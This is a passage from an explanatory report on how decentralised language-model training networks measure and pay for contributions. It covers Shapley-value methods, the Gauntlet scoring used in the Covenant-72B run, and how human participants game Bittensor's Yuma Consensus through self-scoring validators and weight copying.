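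Stealing remains profitable under this rule, because C's two accounts would receive 4 + 1.25 = 5.25 points, which is more than 4.5. *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) calls the similarity penalty a heuristic and describes a marketplace where nobody is given the data, so buyers cannot resell it. Under Gauntlet, however, contributors can download one another's updates.

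In a network of language-model trainers, the penalty would also have the same two weaknesses as FoolsGold. It would penalise honest contributors, because their updates resemble each other. If 20 contributors had pairwise similarities of only 0.1, the network would withhold 73 per cent of their pay. An attacker can also still disguise two copies of an update by adding noise to one and subtracting the same noise from the other. If the noise vector is as long as the original update, the similarity between the disguised copies is exactly zero.

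Agarwal and colleagues also assume that copies don't change the quality of the predictions. But if a network averages all updates with equal weights, submitting A's update twice raises its weight from a half to two thirds, so copying also increases A's influence on the model.

### Avoiding the 2ⁿ combinations

Computing an exact Shapley value requires measuring the gain of every possible group of contributors, and n contributors form 2ⁿ groups, including the empty one. A round with 20 updates, the most that Covenant-72B accepted, has 1,048,576 groups. At one second per group, measuring them all would take 12 days. Standalone gain and leave-one-out each need only 21 measurements for the same round.

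The problem is worse for individual training examples, because measuring a group's gain means training a new model on it. *Data Shapley* (2019), by Ghorbani and Zou, reduces the work by sampling and truncation. The method adds the data one source at a time in a random order and records how much each addition improves the model. Later additions usually matter less, so once the improvements become negligible, it stops and records zero for the remaining sources. It repeats the process with other random orders and averages the results. Truncation saves a lot of work, but it can miss a harmful source that comes after the cut-off.

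Sampling does not always save much. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the estimates are within ε of the true values with probability 1 − δ if the number of random orders exceeds

n ln(2/δ) / 2ε²

For 20 contributors, an error of 0.05 and 95 per cent confidence, this comes to about 14,800 orders, or nearly 300,000 measurements. If the 20 contributors divided a perfect score of 1 equally, each would receive 0.05, so the error could be as large as the payment. The formula is conservative, but detecting small differences in pay would still require many samples.

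In federated learning, the server can measure contributions with less computation than retraining requires. After each round, it can combine different groups of updates and test each combination on validation data, which are texts or images kept for testing. *Private and Robust Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2026) describes a method that measures every group in each round and averages the values over all rounds. GTG-Shapley samples the orders in which updates are added, truncates them and skips rounds in which the model hardly improved.

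Per-round values leave out an update's effect on later rounds. An early update may have helped everyone else train better afterwards, but the server measures only its immediate gain. The server also needs to see individual updates. If encryption hides them, contributors have to calculate their own leave-one-out scores, which selfish contributors could falsify.

### Valuing data during one training run

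Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, avoid testing combinations altogether. Their method, In-Run Data Shapley, estimates the value of each training example while the model trains. A single training step changes the parameters so little that the gains from different examples nearly add up. If they added up exactly, each example would add the same amount in every order, and there would be no need to average over orders. In this first-order version, an example's value in one step is

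value ≈ η × (g · h)

Here η is the learning rate, g is the gradient on the training example and h is the gradient on a validation text. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. If g is (3, 1), h is (2, −1) and η is 0.01, the value is 0.01 × (6 − 1) = 0.05, so training on the example lowers the validation loss by about 0.05. Because of additivity, the program can add up an example's values over the whole run.

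A second-order version subtracts a term for the overlap between examples:

value ≈ η × (g · h) − (η²/2) × (g · HG)

G is the sum of the gradients of all examples in the step. H, the Hessian, is the rate at which the validation gradient changes with the parameters. Suppose a model has one parameter with the value 1, all the gradients and H are 1, and the learning rate η is 0.2. A single example has a value of 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.18. If someone submits it twice, each copy has a value of 0.16, but the owner's total rises from 0.18 to 0.32. The second copy lowers the loss by moving the parameter further in the right direction, but the network could have achieved the same without paying for a second copy by doubling the learning rate.

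Calculating a separate gradient for every example would be slow. Wang and colleagues can avoid this because a layer's gradient for one example is the product of two much shorter lists of numbers, which training already produces. In the simplest case, comparing two gradients in a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs takes about 2,000 multiplications instead of a million.

They tested the method on the small version of GPT-2:

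| Version | Typical error in predicted loss change for one step | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| First-order | under 10% | close to normal |
| Second-order | under 4% | about twice normal |

Both versions were more than 30 times faster than the direct calculation. The errors apply to single steps, though, so they do not show how close the final values are to exact Shapley values. About 16 per cent of the training texts had negative second-order values. In an encouraging but indirect test, Wang and colleagues removed the negatively valued texts and retrained the model, which then reached a chosen loss in about 25 per cent fewer steps.

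The fast calculation works for plain gradient descent but not directly for the Adam algorithm, so Wang and colleagues used gradient descent as a substitute. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) extends the approach to Adam.

An open network would also have to adapt the method to measure the influence of contributors instead of examples. The fast calculation happens during training, on the contributor's own machine, so the contributor could falsify it. A validator could instead calculate one validation gradient and compare it with every contributor's pseudo-gradient. This would take very little compute, but a pseudo-gradient combines many training steps, so the approximation would probably be less accurate than in the GPT-2 tests.

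### The same work, different scores

A contributor's score can also depend on how the network combines updates. In *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, Pejo, Biczok and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers with five participants and five aggregation rules. They compared GTG-Shapley with a score based on how closely each participant's update matched the direction of the combined update.

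In one test, the first participant had correct labels, the last had completely random labels, and the others were in between. With ordinary averaging, the direction-based score fell from 0.215 for the first participant to 0.173 for the last. Switching to Krum, a rule that adopts the single update closest to its neighbours, reversed their ranking. The participant with random labels scored 0.212 and the one with correct labels scored 0.188.

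Pejo and colleagues conclude that advanced aggregation rules substantially distort scores, but their results support this mainly for the direction-based score. The GTG-Shapley scores mostly stayed within their normal variation, but they were not very informative even with ordinary averaging. The participant with correct labels scored 0.203 and the one with random labels 0.189, with standard deviations of about 0.03. Payments based on these scores would differ little between good data and worthless data. Pejo and colleagues kept the number of participants at five partly because most contribution scores approach zero in larger groups.

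*FedRandom* (Geimer, Fiz Pontiveros and State, 2026) proposes averaging Shapley-based scores over many complete training runs, in which the server picks one of five aggregation rules at random in each round. This reduced the standard deviation of the scores by a factor of at least four compared with scores from eight fixed rules. The averaged scores were also closer to the participants' shares of the data in 85 per cent of 324 tests.

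Neither result shows that the scores are right. Runs that all mix the same rules will naturally resemble each other more than runs that each use a different rule, and a participant's share of the data is a poor measure of contribution if the data differ in quality. The method also took 30 complete runs per test, which is practical for a small image classifier but not for a large language model. In *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge*, Luo, Cai and colleagues (2026) still list incentives among the open problems of distributed language-model training.

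### What a fall in loss leaves out

Any measure based on loss rewards contributors for improving the model on the validation data. When Wang and colleagues used a mathematical text for validation, scientific papers received a far larger share of the credit than of the training data. A network that validates only on English web pages would give little credit for work that improves the model's Chinese or coding.

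The validation data must also stay secret until contributors have submitted their work. Pejo and colleagues showed that a participant who knew the server's validation data and the other updates could design an update to maximise its own score. In one series of tests, this more than tripled the attacker's GTG-Shapley score. The attack can improve the model on the validation data, which makes it hard to distinguish from good work. Another attack lowered a rival's score and needed only 1 to 3 per cent of the validation data.

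Even without cheating, scores vary from round to round. Lidin and colleagues' LossScore, a standalone gain, is so noisy that they use a rating system called OpenSkill to combine the rankings from each round. Suppose one contributor's true gain is 1 point higher than another's, and each measurement has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 3 points. The better contributor would score higher in only 59 per cent of single rounds, but its average over 100 rounds would be higher 99 per cent of the time. A newcomer therefore needs many rounds to show how much it contributes.

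The order of the rounds matters too, because loss falls fastest at the beginning. If it falls from 11 to 4 in the first 1,000 rounds and from 4 to 3 in the next 4,000, a network that paid a fixed price per point of loss reduction would pay 28 times as much for an early round as for a late one. Almost any competent contributor could have made the early progress, whereas later improvements are harder to find. This weakens the case for paying early contributors more, even though all later progress builds on theirs. Gauntlet avoids the question by dividing each round's pay into shares that add up to one, however far the loss falls.

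The kind of data that helps also changes during training. In Wang and colleagues' test with the mathematical text, ordinary web pages were useful in the first few steps, then briefly harmful, and finally almost irrelevant. If a network assigns data to contributors, some of the difference in their scores will therefore be due to luck.

### Paying for gain or for computation

A network can avoid these problems by paying a fixed price for each verified training step. Contributors who rent chips know the hourly cost, and a fixed price makes their income equally predictable. They don't lose money because the validation data happened to suit someone else, and they have no reason to sabotage a rival's score. Paying for verified steps also works when each contributor holds only part of the model. In that case nobody can test one update alone, so a scoring method such as CLASP has to infer each contributor's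 effect from the losses of whole chains of contributors.

Paying contributors for gain makes them bear more of the risk. Suppose a round costs a contributor $8 and pays $10 on average, with a standard deviation of $10. After 10 rounds, the contributor has about a 26 per cent chance of having lost money, and after 100 rounds about 2 per cent. A company can take part in enough rounds for profits to offset losses, but a hobbyist who rents chips for a day may not be able to.

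The argument for paying for gain is that the network's purpose is to produce a better model rather than to perform a certain number of calculations. Paying for gain also gives contributors a reason to look for better methods, which a fixed recipe does not. Measuring a gain takes much less computation than repeating 20 minutes of training, and contributors can use any hardware or software.

As evidence that this works, Lidin and colleagues report that the model in their live run at first learned faster per round than a model trained conventionally with the default amount of data. But they could not measure how much data the contributors processed. The contributors may have found better methods, or they may have done more of the same computation, which a network that pays for verified steps would also have rewarded.

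Paying for computation is fairer to contributors when a network already has a good recipe and mainly needs more chips, provided it can afford verification. Paying for gain makes more sense when better methods are still to be found and contributors stay long enough for the noise in their scores to average out. A network could also pay a basic rate for verified work and a bonus for measured gain. This would reduce contributors' risk, but the network would need both kinds of checks, and contributors who wanted to try a different method would have to give up the basic rate.

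## Gauntlet: paying for updates that lower the loss

Gauntlet pays contributors for measured reductions in loss, but a validator doesn't have time to test every contributor's update in every round. The validator therefore runs quick checks on many contributors and a slower loss test on a few, and carries scores over from one round to the next.

### The cheap checks

The validator ignores files that arrive outside the upload window, using the blockchain's clock as the common time. It also checks that each file contains numbers of the right type in the right dimensions.

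Another check looks for contributors whose copy of the model is out of date. Along with the update, each contributor sends two parameter values from every tensor, which is a block of parameters such as a matrix. The validator compares these N values with its own and calculates

SyncScore = (sum of the absolute differences) / (α × N)

In the 2025 run, the network kept only the sign of each entry in the combined update, so every round moved a parameter up or down by the learning rate, α. Dividing by α therefore turns the differences into a rough count of missed rounds. If α is 0.001 and four sampled values are off by 0.001, 0.003, 0.001 and 0.003, the SyncScore is 2.

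The validator fails contributors whose SyncScore exceeds 3. A contributor can be more than three rounds behind and still pass, because upward and downward parameter moves partly cancel. If parameters moved in random directions, a contributor three rounds behind would score only 1.5 on average, and it would have to fall about 15 rounds behind to fail. A dishonest contributor could also keep an up-to-date copy of the model just to report the right values, so this check mainly catches contributors who fall out of sync by accident.

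Each failure multiplies a running score, μ, by 0.75. Three failures in a row reduce μ to 42 per cent of its former value, and ten reduce it to 6 per cent. The validator includes the current top scorers in these checks every round so it can quickly replace any whose software or connection has failed.

### The loss test

For the expensive test, the validator picks a few contributors at random and calculates the LossScore of each one's update on a random sample of text, D:

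LossScore = L(θ, D) − L(θ − βΔ, D)

L is the loss, θ the current parameters and Δ the contributor's pseudo-gradient. The step size β is smaller than the learning rate, because one contributor's update is noisier than the average of many. Lidin and colleagues found that larger steps made negative scores more likely and the ranking of contributors less consistent.

They also expect badly scaled updates to score poorly. But in the 2025 run, LossScore could not have detected that an update had been multiplied by 1,000, because the validator applied only the update's signs, which the multiplication doesn't change. The network handled size separately by scaling the chosen updates to the same length before averaging them.

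The size of a LossScore depends on the text and the stage of training, so scores from different rounds are hard to compare. The order of the contributors within a round is more reliable. Gauntlet therefore feeds only the order into OpenSkill, which keeps an estimate of each contributor's skill and its uncertainty. Beating a highly rated contributor raises a rating more than beating a weak one, and a newcomer's rating moves faster than that of someone with a long record. The validator can therefore compare two contributors' ratings even if it has never tested them in the same round.

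### Testing for copied work

Because OpenSkill would rate a copier as highly as its victim, Gauntlet also assigns each contributor its own portion of the training data in every round. The validator measures the LossScore on both the assigned text and random text. A model usually improves most on text it has just trained on, so an honest contributor's update should score better on the assigned text. A copier's update was trained on someone else's portion, so it should score about the same on both.

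The validator records the result in μ:

new μ = γ × old μ + (1 − γ) × s

Here s is 1 if the update helped more on the assigned text and −1 if it helped more on the random text. The constant γ, between 0 and 1, determines how slowly μ changes. If s is 1 for an honest contributor 80 per cent of the time, its μ settles around 0.6. For a copier, s is 1 half the time, so μ stays around zero.

A run of good luck can still raise a copier's μ. With γ at 0.9, μ would have a standard deviation of about 0.23, so roughly 2 per cent of copying accounts would have a μ above 0.46 at any moment.

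Since s records only which result was better, not by how much, a copier could also download a good update and add a little training on its own assigned text. If that is enough to win most comparisons, the copier will look honest after doing a fraction of the work. The simulations Lidin and colleagues published test the loss rating but not this trick or even plain copying.

### From scores to pay

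The validator scores each contributor by multiplying μ by the OpenSkill rating, then sets the pay by subtracting the lowest score and squaring the result. Updates from the G contributors with the highest scores enter the shared model with a weight of 1/G each.

As published, the 0.75 penalty raises a negative μ instead of lowering it. For example, a failed check moves μ from −0.40 to −0.30, which raises the score of a contributor with a positive rating.

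### One round with four contributors

Suppose Ada trains on the usual amount of data and Ben on twice as much. Carl copies Ben's update. Dee trains honestly, but her copy of the model is so old that she fails the SyncScore check, which reduces her μ from 0.40 to 0.30 before the loss test. The validator tests all four, with γ = 0.9 and G = 2.

| | Fall in loss, random text | Fall in loss, assigned text | μ before loss test | μ after | Rating after | Score | Share of pay |
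|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 20 | 12.8 | 31% |
| Ben | 0.014 | 0.017 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 30 | 19.2 | 65% |
| Carl | 0.014 | 0.013 | 0.05 | −0.055 | 30 | −1.65 | 0% |
| Dee | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 10 | 3.7 | 4% |

Carl's stolen update earns him the same rating as Ben, but his μ is slightly negative, which gives him the lowest score and no pay. The validator selects Ada and Ben, and the network averages their updates. Dee receives a little money although her update doesn't enter the model.

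If a lucky streak had given Carl a μ of 0.46, he would have scored 13.8 and taken Ada's place. The shared model would then have contained Ben's update twice. A party with dozens of copying accounts would often have at least one on such a streak.

### The 1.2-billion-parameter run

The 2025 run lasted 20,000 rounds. In each round, the validators tested how five contributors' updates affected the loss, and the network averaged the updates of the top 15 contributors. Contributors received a standard training program that processed about 400,000 tokens per round. They could change the program, and each round was long enough for a single Nvidia H100 chip to process more.

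Lidin and colleagues compared the result with a model of the same size that they trained conventionally with AdamW, a variant of Adam. That model used the equivalent of 15 contributors who each processed exactly 400,000 tokens per round. They tested both on choosing sensible endings to short passages (HellaSwag), everyday physical reasoning (PIQA) and school science questions (ARC-Easy):

| Model | Training tokens | HellaSwag | PIQA | ARC-Easy |
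|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauntlet run | 100–200 billion (estimate) | 51.0 | 71.4 | 59.2 |
| AdamW | 120 billion | 51.0 | 71.9 | 58.9 |

The practically equal scores show that strangers paid by Gauntlet could train a small model to a normal standard, but not that they did so efficiently, because they may have used up to two thirds more data than the conventional run. The open run's loss fell faster than AdamW's only during the first half.

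Lidin and colleagues suggest that some contributors may have tuned their settings to lower the loss immediately. LossScore measures only the effect of a single step, so it would reward this even if it slowed later progress. Reducing the learning rate, for instance, often lowers the loss at once but makes the following rounds less productive.

They also simulated three contributors. One processed 800,000 tokens per round, one processed 400,000, and one paused for three rounds and then continued with an outdated model. The first contributor's rating rose well above the second's, and the third's soon fell behind. The last result is useful because someone three rounds behind can pass the SyncScore check, though none of the three contributors was trying to cheat.

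An earlier version of the system let contributors' models diverge. Validators then could not tell whether a poor score came from a bad update or from a difference between the contributor's model and their own, so Lidin and colleagues went back to keeping every copy of the model identical.

### Covenant-72B

The next large test, Covenant-72B, was about 60 times bigger. Training began on 12 September, according to *Checkpoint-One*, a progress report from Covenant AI, the group behind both runs. The final report appeared in March 2026. Contributors sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 values in their updates, stored each one in two bits and carried the remainder over to later rounds. This made the files more than 146 times smaller.

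Gauntlet worked much as before, but the network now scaled updates relative to their median length instead of reducing the combined update to signs. An update 50 times as long as the median would therefore have counted about as much as the others. Scaling does not protect against an update that points in a harmful direction.

Open participation made the training harder to plan. Fewer contributors took part than the schedule assumed, so the run needed longer to reach its token target, and the team held the learning rate constant for 13,500 training steps. The total of 1.1 trillion tokens is an estimate, because contributors send updates and not a record of the data they processed. The last checkpoint has the step number 6,190. If an average of 16.9 contributors had each processed a full batch in every round up to that point, the run would have processed about 1.23 trillion tokens in 91 days.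 At the official total, it would have taken 5,500 rounds and 81 days. Covenant AI says it adjusts its token estimates for failed uploads, which may explain some of the difference.

Lidin and colleagues compared the model with two others of similar size trained in conventional data centres, Meta's LLaMA-2-70B from 2023 and K2 from the open-source project LLM360. They also compared it with the whitelisted runs INTELLECT-1 and Consilience. MMLU, the best-known test, consists of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. WinoGrande tests whether a model can identify what a pronoun refers to.

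| Model | Parameters | Tokens | MMLU | HellaSwag | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 67.1 | 80.6 | 75.9 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 65.6 | 84.3 | 80.4 |
| K2 | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 65.5 | 82.9 | 76.4 |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 32.7 | 70.3 | 63.3 |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 24.2 | 63.7 | 57.0 |

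Covenant-72B scored slightly higher than the two conventional models on MMLU and lower on HellaSwag and WinoGrande. Its lead on MMLU came entirely from the last 90 steps, when contributors switched from ordinary web text to about 14 billion tokens of selected material, including instructions, code and mathematics. Its MMLU score rose from 62.5 to 67.1 over those steps. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fully controlled, because the models differ in their data and training methods as well as in who trained them.

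The result is still impressive for a network open to strangers. Gauntlet and the people using it kept a large run going for about three months and produced a competent model. But LLaMA-2-70B is an old baseline. Clark thinks people would have been pleased to use a model like Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024, but that it may seem old-fashioned in 2026.

### The contributors left out

An average of 24.4 contributors submitted updates in each round, and 16.9 of them had their updates included in the model. Several ordinary causes contributed to the exclusion of the other 7.5, so that figure is not a count of the attacks that Gauntlet stopped.

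The first is the cap of 20 contributors per round. If exactly 24.4 contributors had been active in every round, the cap would have excluded 4.4 of them, and the validator would have rejected another 3.1 for some other reason. But participation varied, so the averages do not show how many contributors were excluded by the cap and how many were rejected for other reasons. The team also set the rewards to always attract a few more contributors than there were places, so that anyone who dropped out could be replaced.

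Rejected contributors may have been copying or attacking the model, but they may also have uploaded late, lost synchronisation or trained badly. Lidin and colleagues mention suspected copying as one reason for exclusion but do not report how many contributors they excluded for each reason. At least some of the problems were accidental. Covenant AI reports that the validator sometimes ran out of memory because the model was so large, which could put contributors out of sync, and that the team revised the reward rules during the run to reduce late and outdated submissions.

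The gap also leaves out every attack that succeeded, because a copier or saboteur who fooled the validator would be counted among the 16.9. To find out how well Gauntlet detects cheating, someone would have to submit known copies, lazy updates and harmful updates, and count how many get through. Lidin and colleagues report no such test on the 72B run. They say scaling updates to equal length greatly reduced the impact of Byzantine contributors in the earlier run, but give no figures.

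### How a bad update gets in

In the four-person example, the validator tested everyone. If it tests five of 25 contributors per round, a contributor with a good record who starts sending harmful updates has an 80 per cent chance of avoiding the loss test in the first round and an 11 per cent chance of avoiding it for ten rounds. The quick checks, which always cover the top scorers, would not help, because a harmful update can have the right format and come from an up-to-date model.

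The validator may select a harmful update even if it fails the loss test. Suppose Ben sends one in the next round, finishes last, and also does worse on his assigned text. His μ falls from 0.64 to 0.476. If his rating falls from 30 to 28, his score is still 13.3, far above Dee's, so the validator selects his update. The weight given to past rounds protects honest contributors from one unlucky test, but it also protects an attacker with a good reputation. Scaling limits the damage to one contributor's share of the average, which was about 6 per cent in a typical round of Covenant-72B, and robust averages could limit it further.

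The validator could close part of this gap by testing each selected update once more and rejecting any that raises the loss considerably, whatever the sender's record. This would require about 20 loss tests per round and would sometimes reject honest work, because single tests are noisy.

### Paying for the wrong updates

Because LossScore measures each update's gain on its own, it can undervalue unusual work. Suppose 19 contributors improve the model's English prose and one improves its programming. On a sample of mostly English prose, the programming update may rank last. Yet removing it would hurt the model more than removing any one of the other 19, because those overlap heavily. Shapley values would give the programming update more credit. Gauntlet limits this problem by assigning contributors random samples of the same text, which gives them little opportunity to specialise.

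The reward for innovation may also be weaker than its designers hoped. When contributors to Covenant-72B found ways to process more data, Covenant AI usually noticed and shortened the time allowed for training. This made the network faster and the token estimates more accurate, but it gave contributors who wrote better code less time to use it. TAO Daily's *Covenant AI's TGIF Recap*, which relays the team's own account on a site devoted to Bittensor, reports that token prices and the cost of B200 chips left contributors little room to optimise in the latest run, and that performance stopped improving compared with earlier, smaller runs. The team planned separate competitions for improvements such as new model designs.

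### Relying on one validator

Yuma Consensus combines the scores of several validators, but contributors to the 2025 run relied on the validator with the most stake for both saved copies of the model and the list of selected updates. Covenant AI says that contributors to the 72B run also relied on the validator with the most stake for saved copies, though the most trustworthy validator may fill this role instead.

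A contributor could average a different set of updates from those on the validator's list, but its model would then drift away from the validator's, its scores would fall and it would lose pay. It therefore has a strong reason to follow the list even if it suspects the list is wrong. A dishonest validator could leave out a rival's update or include an accomplice's harmful one. If the validator published a false copy of the model, contributors who are already in step could notice, because they can calculate the correct parameters themselves. A newcomer has no parameters to compare and would have to ask the others.

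Lidin and colleagues say that later versions could decentralise these tasks. Until then, Gauntlet is open to any contributor but needs one validator to be honest and reliable.

### Outside assessments and later runs

Outsiders have mostly assessed the network's size and the quality of its model. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* (2025) found that the network training Covenant-72B was the largest active one of its kind. It ran at about 9 × 10^17 calculations per second, which made it roughly 300 times smaller than a frontier data centre. *Cloud-native and Distributed Systems for Efficient and Scalable Large Language Models* (2026) presents Gauntlet as an example of how to reward useful work and penalise harmful updates, but does not test it. It suggests future research on how to attribute contributions reliably when some participants are Byzantine.

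Later training on the same subnet will provide little evidence about Gauntlet. Covenant AI has left Bittensor and, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'*, intends to continue its work elsewhere. TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live* reports that the subnet's new developer has replaced the old mechanism and wants to train a trillion-parameter model. Even if the developer succeeds, that training will have tested a different set of rules.

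## How rewards are gamed on Bittensor

Under Gauntlet, a contributor's score is one of several things that determine its pay. Bittensor first divides newly issued tokens among its subnets. It then divides each subnet's tokens among the owner, validators and contributors, and combines the validators' scores to set each contributor's payment. At every step, someone may be able to profit without improving a model.

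### From new tokens to a contributor's wallet

Bittensor's blockchain adds a block every 12 seconds. According to Bittensor's *Emissions*, each block creates 0.5 TAO, the network's main token, which comes to about 3,600 TAO a day. The rate halved in December 2025, when the total issued reached 10.5 million TAO, half of the maximum supply, and will halve again at 15.75 million.

Each subnet pays contributors in its own token, called alpha, rather than in TAO. Contributors can exchange alpha for TAO in a pool that holds both. The subnet's share of new TAO goes into this pool and supports alpha's price.

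By default, 18 per cent of the alpha for participants goes to the subnet's owner, 41 per cent to contributors, and 41 per cent to validators and the people who lend them stake. Owners can change this split, but contributors must get at least 33 per cent and validators at most 50. The blockchain normally pays out every 360 blocks, or about 72 minutes. A subnet that issues one alpha per block therefore pays its contributors 147.6 alpha per period. That is worth about 8.4 TAO at 0.0566 TAO per alpha, the price in an official snapshot of subnet 4. A contributor with a tenth of the combined score would receive alpha worth about 0.84 TAO.

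### How Yuma Consensus combines scores

Yuma Consensus limits how far one validator can raise a contributor's pay. Each validator divides a total score of 1 among the contributors. For each contributor, the blockchain then finds the highest score that validators with about half of the stake support, and cuts any higher score down to that limit. In Bittensor's own example, three validators score three contributors:

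| | Stake | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validator 1 | 40% | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Validator 2 | 35% | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Validator 3 | 25% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Limit | | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Share of contributors' pay | | 26.1% | 41.0% | 32.8% |

Validators 1 and 2, which together have 75 per cent of the stake, both gave A at least 0.20. Only validator 1 gave A more, and it has less than half of the stake, so the limit is 0.20. The blockchain cuts validator 1's score for A from 0.60 to 0.20 and multiplies each score by the validator's stake. A's total is 40 × 0.20 + 35 × 0.20 + 25 × 0.10 = 17.5. B's is 27.5 and C's is 22, so A receives 17.5 of 67 parts, or about 26 per cent. Without the limits, A would have received 33.5 per cent.

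The limits also affect the validators' own pay, known as dividends. If the scores stay the same for long enough, a validator's dividends become proportional to its stake multiplied by the part of its scores that lies within the limits. Validator 2 keeps 0.80 of its total score of 1, while the other two keep 0.60 each. Validator 2 earns 42 per cent of the dividends with 35 per cent of the stake, and validator 1 earns 36 per cent of the dividends with 40 per cent of the stake. The dividends adjust slowly because they depend on a running average, called a bond, which moves a tenth of the way towards its new value in each period.

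Yuma Consensus does not calculate Shapley values, although secondary accounts sometimes say it does. None of the formulas in Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus* compares the model with and without a contributor. In the earlier example of two identical updates and a different one, Shapley values gave the contributor of the different update 44 per cent of the total. Yuma Consensus would give that contributor only a third if validators scored all three equally. Validators could calculate Shapley values and submit them as scores, but the blockchain would only combine those scores.

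### Validators who favour their own contributors

Bittensor ignores a score that an account gives itself, unless the account belongs to the subnet's owner. But a validator can open a second account as a contributor and score that one. Suppose validator 1 secretly owns contributor A and gives it the full score of 1. The limit for A stays at 0.20, so A's total doesn't rise. But validator 1 no longer supports B or C, so their totals fall to 12 and 18. A's share of the pay rises from 26 to 37 per cent without any improvement in its work. Without the limits, A's share would have risen to almost 50 per cent.

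Validator 1 is also penalised, because only 0.20 of its scores now lie within the limits. Once the bonds have adjusted, its share of the dividends falls from 36 to 17 per cent. Contributors and validators receive equal amounts by default, so the two accounts together lose more than they gain. Bittensor calls this penalty slashing, but it reduces only the validator's bonds and rewards, not its deposit.

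The penalty is much weaker if the stake belongs to other people. Token holders can delegate their stake to a validator, which keeps part of their dividends as a fee (18 per cent by default in 2024). If all of validator 1's stake were delegated, its own loss would be only 18 per cent of those 19 points, or about 3.4 points, while A would gain almost 11. The delegators would bear the rest until they noticed and moved their stake.

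Bittensor's developers ran simulations with 512 accounts, 64 of them validators. When an honest group held 60 per cent of the stake, honest contributors had to do at least 60 per cent of the useful work to stop the group from losing ground to a coalition that scored only itself. That threshold rose to 73 per cent when honest validators' scores varied with a standard deviation of 40 per cent of their mean. Disagreement among honest validators therefore helps the coalition, which is a concern for a training subnet where individual loss tests are noisy.

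None of this protects a subnet against a coalition with most of the stake, because that coalition sets the limits. In *Bittensor Protocol*, Lui and Sun (2025) analysed 6.7 million daily records of 121,567 wallets on 64 subnets, from March 2023 to 12 February 2025. In the median subnet, the richest 1 per cent of wallets held about 90 per cent of the stake. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1 per cent of the wallets could form such a coalition.

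These percentages make the network look more concentrated than a count of validators alone would, because most wallets belonged to contributors, who don't need a large stake. Even among validators, the richest 1 per cent held about 66 per cent of the stake in the median subnet. Counting wallets can also understate concentration, because one person can own several. The figures show how easily a coalition could have formed, but they don't show that one did, and they end the day before a major change to the staking rules. Lui and Sun work for FLock.io, which also builds decentralised AI.

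They also found that contributors' pay was only weakly correlated (about 0.1 to 0.3) with a performance score called trust. But trust measured how much of a contributor's score remained after clipping, not the quality of their work directly, so the result is weak evidence that the network rewarded the wrong people. Bittensor has since stopped calculating trust.

Lui and Sun propose capping the stake counted for each wallet at the 88th percentile. In their calculations, a majority would then require about 20 per cent of the wallets instead of 1 to 2 per cent. But this assumes that large holders would not move their tokens. A holder with 100 times the maximum could spread the tokens over 100 wallets and keep all of its influence. The cap would therefore encourage holders to create fake identities, which they don't need when votes are weighted by their full stake.

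### Copying other validators' scores

The best-documented form of gaming on Bittensor is weight copying, in which a validator copies the scores (called "weights") that others have published to save the cost of testing contributors. *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (Opentensor, 2024) reported that some validators were doing this and earning as much as honest ones, or more.

A copier can earn more than a validator that does the testing because Yuma Consensus rewards agreement. Its best strategy is to submit the limits, scaled to add up to 1. In the three-validator example, a small copier that did this would keep 0.80 of its scores. It would earn as much per token as validator 2 and a third more than validators 1 and 3, even though all three had done the testing. Weight copying is a version of the verifier's dilemma in which a checker earns most by guessing what the other checkers will say. If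 most validators copy, the consensus may rest on the work of only a few.

Bittensor counters score copying with a scheme called commit-reveal. In the version Opentensor proposed in 2024, a validator first publishes a hash of its scores and reveals them later. The hash also covers a random number, because otherwise the same scores would always produce the same hash and a copier could recognise scores it had seen before. In the current version, validators encrypt their scores and the blockchain reveals them automatically after a set delay. Until then, a copier can copy only old scores.

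The delay reduces a copier's earnings only if the right scores change in the meantime. Suppose the right scores for three contributors change from 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and the copier submits the old ones. If all other validators submit the new scores, only 0.6 of the copier's total score of 1 counts, and it earns 40 per cent less per token than they do. Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem* says that commit-reveal cannot work when rankings are too static, and tells subnet owners to design tasks that require contributors to keep improving.

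Gauntlet's design conflicts with this advice because its ratings carry over from round to round. When ratings change more slowly, old scores stay more accurate, so a copier loses less by using them.

Opentensor simulated a copier with 5 per cent of the stake on 30 subnets, using just under two days of real scores and delays of up to 23 hours. A long enough delay pushed the copier's pay per token below the median validator's on 20 subnets. None of the delays did so on the other ten, which included subnet 9, where contributors competed to pretrain models.

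Even the successful delays left copying attractive. On five of the 20 subnets, the copier still earned about 95 per cent of the median rate. If the median validator earned $1,000 a day from the same stake, the copier would lose $50 a day in dividends but still come out ahead if honest testing cost more than that. The copier's pay did not fall below 82 per cent of the median on any subnet, the point at which delegating its stake to an honest validator would have been more profitable.

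Longer delays also disadvantage new contributors, who wait longer for their work to affect their pay. A subnet can remove poorly scored accounts after an initial protection period, so a newcomer might be removed before its good scores are revealed on the blockchain. *Weight Copying in Bittensor* recommends extending the protection period by the length of the delay. On most of the 20 subnets, delays longer than about six hours brought little further benefit.

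### Dividing the money among subnets

Subnets also compete for emissions, and Bittensor has repeatedly changed the rules. Until February 2025, the 64 largest validators decided each subnet's share. Since then, the shares have depended on trading in the subnets' own tokens. In April 2026, according to TAO Daily's *The 82/18 Split That Turns Bittensor Into a Holding Company for Intelligence*, subnets gained emissions when they attracted stake and received less when they lost it.

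The rules that Bittensor now publishes use prices instead. The calculation has three steps:

1. A subnet's initial share is its average token price divided by the sum of all eligible subnets' average prices.
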